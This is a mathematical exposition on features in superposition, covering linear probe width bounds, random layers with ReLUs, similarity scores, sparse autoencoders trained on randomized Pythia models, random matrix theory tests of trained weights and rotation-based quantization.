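Garg and colleagues bounded the width that linear probes need for a uniform guarantee. With M features, k of them active, and a fixed error, order k² log M dimensions are enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k) are necessary for any choice of directions and probes. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, as with basis pursuit. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width needed for linear probes, while roughly doubling it for basis pursuit.

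The proof that order k² log M suffices uses matched probes. If every pair of unit directions overlaps by less than τ/k, then k active features with values between −1 and 1 can disturb a reading by less than τ in total. Random directions have overlaps this small, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

m ≥ (2k²/τ²)(2 ln M + ln(1/δ))

For a million features, k = 50, τ = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 645,000 dimensions, not far short of one per feature. At width 4,096, the same formula covers only three active features. The overlaps between the Reed–Solomon directions described earlier never exceed 3/64, so with those directions the argument covers ten active features out of nearly 17 million.

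The proof that no scheme can do much better uses the M × M table of products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Because the vectors have m dimensions, the table has rank at most m. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, or the probes would misread features that are active alone. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every group of M/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair that interferes by more than τ/k.

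Joining each such pair with an edge gives a graph in which every large group of points contains an edge. By Turán's theorem, such a graph must have many edges, so some probe picks up more than τ/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. If those k features are all active and the probe's own feature is not, the reading is off by more than τ, so the scheme fails.

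The lower bound applies only when τ exceeds k^(3/2)·√(5/M). With a million features and τ = 1/2, that means k can be at most 36. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so we can use it to work out how the necessary width grows, but not the width a particular network needs.

The proof covers probes that differ from the feature directions. Such probes can read features accurately even when the feature directions are close together. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), only 45° apart, the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues extend the idea to large numbers of features by adding one long shared vector to every feature direction and a different long vector to every probe. All the feature directions are then nearly parallel, and each probe is nearly perpendicular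 to the feature it reads, but the readings stay accurate. The overlap between each probe and the other features' directions must be small. These arrangements need long vectors, and a long probe magnifies any noise in the activations.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that giving each probe a neuron's bias and activation function barely changes the uniform bound. They assume each feature is 0 or 1 and require only that each neuron's output be positive exactly when its feature is active. For k below √M, the necessary width still grows at least like (k²/log k) log(M/k).

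Activation functions such as the ReLU never decrease as their input increases. If a neuron's output is higher for one input than for another, its inner product must also be higher. So whenever such a neuron can separate inputs where a feature is active from those where it is inactive, a threshold on the inner product alone can too.

The result concerns the worst k-sparse input, so it is compatible with the gains from a ReLU in small models. With a negative bias, a ReLU also sets small positive errors to zero, which removes most of the interference on inactive features. The bound does not apply to readers with two or more layers.

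### Typical inputs

For a uniform guarantee, a reader must handle the most damaging set of k features, even if that set never occurs in practice. Vompa asks instead what happens when the active features are fixed without regard to their directions, which are drawn uniformly at random. Without noise, matched probes then read all M features within τ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/τ²) ln(2M/δ)

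The width now grows in proportion to k, because random overlaps partly cancel and the interference has variance at most k/m. The chance that the interference reaches τ in one reading is at most 2 exp(−mτ²/(2k)), and summing this bound over M readings gives the formula. Treating the interference as Gaussian predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare, in simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, widths from 64 to 512 and up to 24 active features.

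The table compares sufficient widths for a million features with 50 active. The linear rows use τ = 1/2 and δ = 1%.

| Reader | Inputs covered | Sufficient width m | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | One fixed input | 2k ln(M/k) + 5k/4 | 1,053 |
| Basis pursuit | Every k-sparse input | 11.7k(1.5 + ln(M/k)) | 6,672 |
| Matched probes | One fixed input | (2k/τ²) ln(2M/δ) | 7,646 |
| Matched probes | Every k-sparse input | (2k²/τ²)(2 ln M + ln(1/δ)) | 644,724 |

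Linear probes need more than 80 times as much width for worst-case inputs as for typical ones. On a single fixed input, matched probes need about seven times as much width as basis pursuit, even though basis pursuit is exact and the probes are only accurate to within 1/2.

Vompa's probability is taken over both the random directions and the input, but a network draws its random matrix once and uses it on every input. If δ is reduced to one in ten thousand, then for any input distribution chosen independently of the matrix, at least 99% of matrices fail on at most 1% of inputs. This raises the required width only to 9,488.

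*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for readers with a bias and a ReLU, where the reader only has to identify which features are active. If each feature is active independently at random, and the directions are spread evenly with small overlaps, a layer can handle up to order m/log M active features. In the worst case, the limit for a Gaussian matrix is between order √(m/log M) and order √m.

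They also give an exact worst-case test that, unlike the restricted isometry property, is easy to run on a real matrix. Each feature's total is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. The reader can handle every set of up to k active features exactly when every feature's total is below its squared length. For a typical feature among a million random directions at width 4,096, the total is about 0.93 for k = 7 and 1.06 for k = 8. So the eight most harmful features in a million can cause a mistake when active together, even though 50 active features chosen at random rarely disturb any given reading.

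Real features don't become active at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may also have similar directions. The typical-input formulas don't cover overlaps that depend on which features occur together. A random matrix adds its own overlaps, but these don't depend on which features occur together if the matrix is independent of the features.

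### Features that are already in superposition

The formulas above assume that every feature gets a fresh random direction at the layer's output. But a layer deep inside a network usually receives features already in superposition, with unit directions wᵢ at width n. The random matrix R maps these to directions Rwᵢ at width m, and we want to know how much interference R adds.

Take two features with directions u and v and overlap c = ⟨u, v⟩. Write v = cu + √(1 − c²)·z, where z is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Because R is Gaussian, Ru and Rz are independent, and each has m independent entries of variance 1/m. The new overlap is

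⟨Ru, Rv⟩ = c‖Ru‖² + √(1 − c²)·⟨Ru, Rz⟩

On average ‖Ru‖² is 1 and ⟨Ru, Rz⟩ is 0, so the new overlap has mean c. R preserves the old overlap on average and adds a random error. The variance of ‖Ru‖² is 2/m and that of ⟨Ru, Rz⟩ is 1/m, so the error has variance

2c²/m + (1 − c²)/m = (1 + c²)/m

If the original directions were themselves spread at random, c has mean zero and variance 1/n. Since c² is then tiny, the total variance of the overlap after the layer is about

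1/n + 1/m

Suppose that n = m = 4,096 and 50 features are active at strength 1. Before the random matrix, a matched probe's reading has a typical error of √(50/4,096) = 0.11. After the matrix, a probe matched to the feature's new direction has a typical error of √(100/4,096) = 0.16. Each further random layer of the same width adds another 1/m to the variance of an overlap. After ten linear layers, that variance is about 11/4,096 and the typical error is 0.37.

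These errors affect decisions more than one might expect. If the reader counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 1/2, it wrongly counts about 3 of the million features as active before the first random layer, about 690 after one layer, and about 86,000 after ten. After ten layers, it also misses about four of the 50 features that are active.

The next layer reads far fewer than a million features because, as Garg and colleagues point out, a layer contains only as many probes as it has neurons. With 16,384 neurons that each read one feature, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05 before the random matrix, 11 after one layer and 1,400 after ten. In this model, matched probes work tolerably well after one random layer but badly after ten.

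The damage also depends on the width. If the layer expands from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions, as a typical MLP layer does, the error rises only from 0.11 to 0.12. If it shrinks to 1,024 dimensions, the error rises to 0.25.

### Undoing the random matrix

Matched probes are not always the best ones. When R is square, the reader can almost certainly undo it, as in the earlier thought experiment, by using the probe bᵢ = (R⁻¹)ᵀwᵢ instead of Rwᵢ. If h is the activation vector before the random matrix, the reading is

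⟨(R⁻¹)ᵀwᵢ, Rh⟩ = ⟨wᵢ, R⁻¹Rh⟩ = ⟨wᵢ, h⟩

This is exactly the reading the matched probe would have given before R. In the example, the error falls back from 0.16 to 0.11, and the same argument works for ten square layers. Inverting R explicitly doesn't help basis pursuit, because the lists that fit Rh are the same ones that fit h.

Inversion removes the interference that R added but leaves the interference that was there before. A result by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, shows that R does not affect the best that any linear probe can do. Among probes that read feature i at its true strength, the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps with the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

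hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

is the feature's leverage. Multiplying all the directions by an invertible matrix leaves hᵢ unchanged, because the matrix cancels.

The features' leverages add up to the width, so average interference under the best probes is lowest when every feature has the same leverage. Borobia and colleagues found that seven sets of random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum. All 40 trained matrices they measured (24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices) had more interference than random directions of the same shape, with mean squared overlaps 0.6% to 20% above the minimum.

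Inverting a square random matrix R amplifies noise along the directions that R shrinks almost to zero. If noise with standard deviation s enters each coordinate after R, a probe's reading contains noise of size s times the probe's length, which is about 1 for a matched probe.

We can find the length of the inverse probe by choosing coordinates in which wᵢ is the first input direction. The probe must then be perpendicular to the other n − 1 columns of R, which leaves only one direction when n = m. The first column's component along that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m, or 1/64. For a full-strength reading, the probe must have length 64/|g|, where g is a standard Gaussian, so its median length is about 95.

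Noise of 0.0012 per coordinate would therefore add an error of about 0.11 to a typical reading, as much as the interference that inversion removes. The signal is about 0.11 per coordinate, so noise at 1% of its size cancels the benefit of inversion. In a trained network, this noise could include anything else that reaches the same activations, such as the outputs of other layers. One compromise is to invert R only along the directions it transmits well.

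Wider layers avoid most of this problem. If R expands n dimensions to m = 4n, many probes are perpendicular to the other columns, and the shortest has a length of about √(4/3) = 1.15. With that probe, a later layer can remove all the added interference while increasing the noise by only 15%. If R instead reduces the number of dimensions and the original directions were evenly spread, the best linear probes reduce the variance of an overlap to about 1/m, compared with 1/n + 1/m for matched probes.

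The amplification multiplies across layers, so an inverse probe for a stack of ten square layers typically has a length of about 10²⁰. A probe that long would amplify even double-precision rounding errors until they were larger than the signal.

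## Random layers with nonlinearities and depth

A real layer applies a nonlinearity after its matrix. With a ReLU and no bias, a random layer computes ReLU(Rx), which sets about half of its m outputs to zero on any input. Because none of the outputs are negative, the output vectors for different inputs point in more similar directions than the inputs did. A reader can correct for most of this after one layer, but usually not after many layers, unless something in the network stops the errors from building up.

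### What a ReLU does to angles

Take two unit vectors x and y at an angle t. If we project a neuron's row of R onto the plane containing x and y, every direction in that plane is equally likely. The neuron is active for both inputs only if the projected row lies within 90° of both, which leaves an arc of π − t out of 2π. Averaging the product of the neuron's two outputs over this arc and adding up all m neurons gives

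average of ⟨ReLU(Rx), ReLU(Ry)⟩ = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/(2π)

At t = 0 this is 1/2, the average squared length of an output. Dividing by 1/2 gives the cosine of the new angle t′:

cos t′ = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π

In a wide layer, the actual cosine is close to this value. Nachum, Hązła and colleagues, in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, trace the formula to Cho and Saul's 2009 work.

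Opposite inputs come out orthogonal, because no neuron is active for both. Orthogonal inputs come out with cosine 1/π, or 0.32, which rises to 0.49 after two layers, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. For small angles, t′ is about t − t²/(3π), so an angle of 10° shrinks by only 0.2°.

### Subtracting the shared part

A cosine of 0.32 between the outputs for unrelated inputs is about 20 times the typical overlap of random directions at width 4,096, but all of it comes from a component that every output shares. For an input of length 1, the average output of each neuron is 1/√(2πm), so every output vector contains a constant vector with this value in each entry. Its squared length is 1/(2π), a fraction 1/π ≈ 0.32 of the output's total squared length. Subtracting this constant vector makes the outputs for orthogonal inputs orthogonal again, apart from random errors of order 1/√m.

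After several layers the entries of the shared part are no longer equal, but a reader can still estimate the shared part by averaging the activations over many inputs. Suppose every pair in a large set of unit-length outputs has cosine c. Their mean has squared length c, and its inner product with each output is also c. Subtracting the mean from two outputs changes their inner product to c − c − c + c = 0. So for inputs that started out orthogonal, the reader can remove even the cosine of 0.87 that builds up over ten layers.

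The next layer can subtract the mean activation vector μ using its bias, because W(y − μ) = Wy − Wμ and Wμ is a constant. This works only if the inputs have similar lengths, because the shared part grows with the length of the input. Subtraction also leaves a smaller signal, so noise from elsewhere does more damage. The part that differs between inputs makes up 51% of the squared length after two layers and 13% after ten.

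### What a linear reader loses

Features in superposition are added together, and the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For a Gaussian input, the ReLU's output splits into a constant shared by all inputs, a linear term equal to half the input, and a remainder uncorrelated with the input. The linear term accounts for 73% of the output's variance, and the remainder, which acts as noise for a linear probe, accounts for the other 27%.

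Doubling the matched probe restores each feature to its true strength. With k features active at strength 1, the layer then adds interference with variance 2k/m, or (2 − 2/π)k/m ≈ 1.36k/m if the reader subtracts the shared part. The matrix alone adds k/m.

In the earlier example, with 50 active features already in superposition and all widths equal to 4,096, a random matrix raised the typical reading error from 0.11 to 0.16. Adding the ReLU raises it to 0.17, or to 0.19 if the reader does not remove the shared part. For a linear reader, one random ReLU layer is therefore only slightly worse than one random matrix.

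Ten layers are much worse because every layer weakens the linear term, so the probe has to be longer and picks up more noise. Even if we remove the shared part and restore the length after every layer, each layer adds 1.36 times as much variance as the one before. After ten layers the typical error is 0.99, which is as large as the features themselves, compared with 0.37 for ten random matrices.

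A nonlinear reader can do better, because an active neuron's output is exactly the inner product of its row of R with the input. If the layer expands n dimensions to 4n, about 2n neurons are active, which gives twice as many linear equations as unknowns. A reader with access to R can therefore solve for the input exactly. The reader has to use a different set of equations for each input, which a single linear probe can't do.

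With fewer neurons, the reader can run basis pursuit on the active ones. Choosing rows by whether they are active biases them, but if we flip the sign of both sides of each equation by a coin toss, the solutions stay the same and the rows are again ordinary Gaussian vectors. The ReLU therefore leaves basis pursuit with about half of its measurements. By the single-input count used earlier, a layer of 4,096 neurons can handle about 104 active features out of a million, compared with 227 without the ReLU.

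### The theory of random networks, and a correction

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) develops a general theory of what such layers preserve. Its bounds depend on the Gaussian mean width ω, the average extent of the set of possible inputs along a random Gaussian vector. For k-sparse combinations of M features, ω is at most of order √(k ln(M/k)), so sparse inputs count as low-dimensional even when M is very large.

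Their first result uses only which neurons are on. A neuron is on for one input and off for the other with probability t/π, so the share of neurons that differ estimates the angle t. Giryes and colleagues show that the error is at most of order (ω²/m)^(1/6) for all pairs of inputs at once. This bound makes the map a stable embedding, but the guarantee is weak because halving the bound takes 64 times the width.

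The second result is that some algorithm can recover a layer's input from its output with an error of order ω/√m, so halving the error takes four times the width. Both results first appeared in a short note by the same researchers, *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014). To extend the theory to whole networks, the 2015 paper proves that a random layer only slightly increases the number of small balls needed to cover the data. Each layer's output is therefore a suitable input set for the next, and the theorems apply at every depth, although errors can still accumulate.

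Giryes and colleagues also claimed that random layers help with classification. Inputs from the same class usually have smaller angles between them, and the paper concluded that a random ReLU layer shrinks distances more when the angle is small. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced this claim to a sign error. The correct average squared distance between the outputs is

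½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖(sin t − t cos t)/π

and the original formula had a plus where the minus is. Two opposite unit vectors are enough to expose the mistake. Their outputs have squared length 1/2 each and no negative entries, so the squared distance between them can't exceed 1. The original formula gives 3, and the corrected one gives 1.

For unit vectors, the corrected formula multiplies the squared distance by about 1/2 when the inputs are close together, by 0.34 when they are orthogonal and by 1/4 when they are opposite. So distances shrink more when the angle between inputs is larger, which makes classes harder to separate. Gulcu and Güngör point out that the original experiments had already shown this. In a random network applied to small photographs, the nearest images from different classes moved closer together, while the farthest images from the same class moved apart.

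The error does not affect the results on stable embedding, recovery or angles. Gulcu and Güngör also prove that, up to a small error, a sufficiently wide random layer keeps every squared distance between a quarter and a half of its original value. A single layer therefore keeps well-separated inputs apart, but it doesn't treat inputs of the same class differently from other inputs.

The angle map describes at least one trained network fairly well. Giryes and colleagues measured 30,000 angles between inputs to a 19-layer image classifier. For initial angles below 45°, they approximated the map as a 5% reduction per layer, which predicts that 66% of the original angle remains after eight layers and 44% after 16. The measured ratios clustered close to these values. Many different matrices could produce this shrinkage, so it does not show that the trained weights are random.

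Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every patch of an image, can shrink angles much less. Nachum and colleagues prove that when the input cosine is ρ, the output cosine of a random convolutional ReLU layer lies roughly between max(ρ, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2. The output cosine follows the map for ordinary layers when the images are Gaussian noise, but it stayed close to ρ for pairs of natural images from three datasets. This is probably because most small patches of a photograph are nearly uniform. Two uniform patches of different brightness are parallel vectors, and the ReLU map leaves an angle of zero unchanged.

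### Residual connections, normalization and thresholds

In a transformer's residual stream, a feature written early keeps its original direction. Suppose that ten random blocks each add a vector in a random direction, with a squared length one tenth of the stream's current squared length. In the example with 50 active features, the typical error in reading a feature along its original direction rises from 0.11 to 0.18, and the cosine between initially orthogonal inputs rises to 0.24. After ten random ReLU layers without residual connections, the error is 0.99 and the cosine is 0.87. The error and cosine in the residual stream would be higher if the blocks added longer vectors.

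The common form of normalization, layer normalization, subtracts the average entry from a vector and rescales the result to a standard length. Applied directly after a random ReLU layer, it removes the shared part, because the entries of that part are all equal. Small overlaps between inputs then shrink to 73% of their size at each layer. But small disturbances can also become large. The squared distance between nearly identical inputs grows by 47% per layer, or about 46-fold over ten layers, because the layer removes something they have in common and rescales what is left.

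In a transformer block, a second matrix usually follows the nonlinearity and maps the shared part to a different fixed vector. Layer normalization then no longer removes this vector exactly, but a learned bias still can.

Thresholds can stop errors from accumulating. If a neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1, and interference is too small to push its reading across the threshold, the interference does not affect the output. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse layers of these neurons that read features from random directions and write their outputs to a shared stream in fresh random directions. Let k be the largest number of features active in the stream before any reading, and Q the total number of readings across all layers. For neurons that each detect one feature with a threshold at 1/2, they find that a width of about 8k ln Q is sufficient.

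With k = 50 and 16,384 readings per layer, this comes to a width of about 3,900 dimensions for one layer, 4,800 for ten and 5,700 for a hundred. The width grows slowly because every layer starts again from clean values. However, k has to include everything the layers add to the stream. If a layer detects every pair of active features, 50 active features produce 1,225 active outputs, and the same formula then gives about 95,000 dimensions.

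Where the threshold is set also matters a great deal. Li and colleagues simulated a layer that had to detect all pairs among 1,024 active features. At one layer width, a threshold adjusted to the expected interference gave a completely correct output in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold halfway between the ideal readings for one and two active features did so in only 2.

These units remove noise because their weights align with the features they detect. A random layer's rows are not aligned with the features, so its ReLUs mix features together and add noise. Random directions can therefore support a deep computation if learned layers read from them, but a stack of purely random layers lacks this noise removal.

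### Why similarity scores can mislead

Researchers often compare two layers or networks with a similarity score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low score after a random layer can be badly misleading as evidence that the layer has lost features. One standard method, representational similarity analysis, takes the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two sets of results.

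Liu and colleagues prove that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the score depends only on the overlaps between feature directions in each network. If two networks represent the same M features in independent random directions at width m, the score is about m/(m + M). For a million features at width 4,096, that is 0.004, even though both networks represent the same features. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common score, has the same limit, and scores based on linear regression behave similarly.

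The same theory applies to a layer's input and output. If the n input activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, multiplying them by a random matrix lowers the score from 1 to 1/√(1 + n/m). For a square matrix the score is 0.71, even though the matrix is invertible and the layer loses no information.

Even the ranking of scores can be wrong. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair compressed its features more. Comparing recovered features works better. When the researchers recovered features using autoencoders trained with access to the true features, the regression score returned to nearly 1, provided that the networks were wide enough for recovery. For pairs of real vision models, whose true features are unknown, comparing features found by sparse autoencoders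 also raised the score in most cases.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomized language models

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a language model with random weights. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and activated 32 of them for each token.

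They compared five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model, and the second was its saved state from before training. The third replaced all the trained weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each original matrix. The fourth did the same but kept the trained embeddings. Some other experiments adapt the embeddings to the random layers, but this one did not. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

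To score a latent, a second language model wrote an explanation of the text that activated it. The model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent had been active on those tokens. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The random models scored close to the trained ones, while the control scored about 0.5. Measures of reconstruction quality for the autoencoders were also broadly similar for trained and random models, and usually worse for the control.

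These scores don't measure how much of a model's computation the latents explain. In Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried a tiny autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the large autoencoder, but its latents scored about as high on explanations.

Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. The entropy is low if a latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low at every depth in the random ones, where the few latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations.

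In a fully randomized version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", and another to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. These latents responded to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent at layer 16 responded to numbers in street addresses from several European countries. Its explanation scored 0.96 even though its activity was spread over many tokens.

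Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* criticized the experiment. One argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and noted that all the sampled latents from random models seemed to be of this kind. The same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder on a random one-layer model in 2023. Many of its latents also responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not make sense of them. Another commenter blamed the way researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and expected the latents from random models to be much worse in quality.

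The entropy measurements support this criticism, and Heap and colleagues largely agree with it. They claim only that a high average score is not evidence of a learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

They suggest two reasons why random models yield explainable latents. The activations may already contain sparse features that random layers preserve, or the random layers may make their inputs look sparser. To test this, they generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise with no sparse features through a small random ReLU network. Before this step, autoencoders could represent the sparse data with far fewer active latents than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, because the network had made the noise look sparse too. Word embeddings also looked sparser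 after passing through a random network.

So a random layer has not necessarily preserved features just because an autoencoder can describe its output with a few latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, where they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An autoencoder can therefore miss features that are present, and produce convincing latents without having learned good directions.

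The single-token latents are more informative because we know what they correspond to in the input. A latent that responds to "Stark" at layer 20 of a fully randomized model shows that the token's identity is still readable after 20 random layers. This is an easy case because each position starts with exactly one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the embedding is 1-sparse, and the residual stream carries it forward directly. A feature such as "number in a street address" depends on several tokens, and some layer has to compute it before later layers can carry it. The random Pythia models pass on sparse structure that was already in their input, but there is no sign that they build such abstract features.

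## What it means for a weight matrix to look like noise

The weights of the randomized Pythia models were random by construction. In an ordinary trained network, researchers have to judge which parts look random by comparing a weight matrix's statistics with those of a random matrix. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* reports that most singular values of trained image classifiers match the random prediction, and takes this as a sign that large parts of the weights are still random. But a match shows only that the matrix is noise-like, meaning it passes a stated test. Each test examines a few properties, which learned weights can also have.

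### The distribution of entries

The simplest test compares the histogram of a matrix's entries with a Gaussian curve. One measure of the fit is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian and much higher if there are extreme outliers. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the entries and that of the Gaussian.

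A histogram of a matrix's entries ignores their positions. If we draw one row of Gaussian numbers and copy it into every row, the histogram still looks Gaussian, but the matrix responds to only one input direction. Trained matrices often have Gaussian-looking histograms too. *ICQuant* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, found extreme outliers mostly in the first layers, while the weights in other layers looked Gaussian.

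### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. With m rows, n columns, m at least n and entries of variance 1/m, the share of singular values near s is proportional to the density

p(s) = (m/n) · √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πs)

between the edges

s₋ = 1 − √(n/m) and s₊ = 1 + √(n/m)

and zero outside them. For a square matrix the edges are 0 and 2. For a layer that expands 4,096 dimensions to 16,384, they are 0.5 and 1.5. If the entries have some other variance σ², both edges are multiplied by σ√m. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but at width 4,096 the largest singular value of a random matrix is almost always within 1% of the upper edge.

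Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested several image classifiers in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. In a small network with 512 neurons per hidden layer, most singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, with a few larger outliers. They used a modified curve, setting its lower edge to the smallest singular value and fitting its upper edge and variance to the data, which makes a match easier.

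In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied the law to the language models Bert, Pythia and Llama. The query matrices, which help determine where each token's attention goes, had large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which write the results of attention to the residual stream, were much closer to the law in all three models.

The Marchenko–Pastur law does not constrain which directions a matrix connects. We could take 4,096 orthogonal features, pair each with an output direction of our choice, and give the pairs stretching factors that follow the law. The resulting matrix would pass the test perfectly, even though we chose every connection in it.

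The test can also miss a strong connection added to a random matrix. Suppose training adds a piece that sends the unit input direction v to θu, where u is a unit output direction. A standard result in random matrix theory is that this piece creates an outlier in a large square matrix only if θ is above 1, and the outlier then lies at about θ + 1/θ. At θ = 0.9 there is no outlier, and no singular vector lines up with u or v. But the input v still produces an output of 0.9 along u, while the random part contributes only about 1/64 (0.016) at width 4,096, so a later layer could easily read this connection.

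Thamm and colleagues also tested the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, very small gaps are rare. When the gaps are rescaled to average 1, their density at size x is close to (πx/2)exp(−πx²/4). The gaps in the trained networks matched this formula, even in a network whose weights had moved far from their initial values. So this test doesn't show how much learning has changed a matrix.

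### Singular vectors and activations

The singular vectors of a random matrix point in random directions. For an input width of n, the entries of each input singular vector should look like Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√n, a pattern called the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues found that most singular vectors in their fully connected layers passed this test, while those with the largest singular values tended to fail.

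A vector fails the test if, for example, it is concentrated on a few neurons or its entries have an unusual distribution. But a learned feature spread evenly over thousands of neurons can also have Gaussian-looking entries. The test can therefore detect some learned directions, but it can't show that a direction is meaningless.

A better test uses the network's activations. Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and calculated the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs, whose eigenvectors are the directions in which the activations vary independently. They then measured each singular vector's largest overlap with any of these directions. In one Bert layer with 768 input dimensions, the singular vectors of outliers had overlaps above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. Overlaps were much lower inside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and negligible in a Pythia attention-output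 matrix with no outliers.

This test can still miss features in superposition. A covariance matrix has at most n eigenvectors, so if there are many more features than dimensions, most features can't have an eigenvector of their own. A weight matrix that reads a million features might therefore not overlap strongly with any single eigenvector.

### Three sources of random-looking weights

Some random-looking weights may be initial values that training barely changed. Thamm and colleagues describe the weights of their image classifiers as a random bulk left from initialization plus a few learned directions. We can check this by subtracting a saved copy of the initial weights from the trained weights.

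Without a copy of the initial weights, knowing the training method can help determine whether a random-looking bulk is left over from initialization. Many optimizers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 100,000 steps reduce the contribution of the initial weights to 5% of its original size. Some networks start certain matrices at zero, like the output projections in *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), so a random-looking bulk in those matrices must have come from training.

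Training can add random fluctuations to the weights because each step uses a small random batch of examples. When Thamm and colleagues subtracted a layer's initial weights from its final ones, the difference also had a random-looking bulk, along with a few stronger directions. Batch noise could explain the bulk, but so could learned content spread over many nearly random directions.

Thamm and colleagues conclude that a network whose weights pass every test for randomness may still have learned something. In their example, a "teacher" network with random weights labels the training data, and a "student" network of the same design learns to copy it. A perfect student can end up with the teacher's weights, which pass the tests even though the student learned them all. But they argue that image classification is different, because a network can encode the rule it learns in a few directions.

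In a "lazy" network, whose weights barely move during training, the singular values and singular vectors of the second hidden layer still looked random after training. The network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. Restoring that layer's initial weights reduced the accuracy to 42.3%, so the tests for randomness had missed a learned change worth about eight percentage points. They missed it because the change was so small compared with the random initial weights.

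### Rotating a matrix until it looks random

Suppose that a matrix W₁ writes to a space and another matrix W₂ reads from it, with no nonlinearity in between. We choose a random rotation Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

and the network computes exactly the same function.

This thought experiment makes the learned matrices themselves look random, whereas the earlier one inserted a random matrix. Multiplying W₁ by a random rotation Q rotates each of its columns. *SoloQ* (2026) notes that after a random rotation, each coordinate of any unit vector in m dimensions is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/m. If the columns have similar lengths, the histogram of all the entries in QW₁ therefore looks Gaussian. Its output singular vectors also look random.

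Rotation does not change the singular values, so the Marchenko–Pastur test still detects any outliers. If W₁ is the identity matrix, for example, the rotated matrix is Q. Its entries look Gaussian, but all its singular values are 1, whereas those of a random square matrix are spread between 0 and 2.

Engineers use this trick to compress language models by quantization, which stores each number in only a few bits. The numbers in a group usually share one scale, so a single outlier forces all the others onto a coarse grid. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) removes outliers by rotating a model's residual stream and absorbing the rotations into the neighbouring weight matrices. Once the normalization step's learned scaling factors are moved into the weights, the step only divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. The rotated model therefore gives the same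 outputs as the original until its numbers are rounded. With rounding to 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

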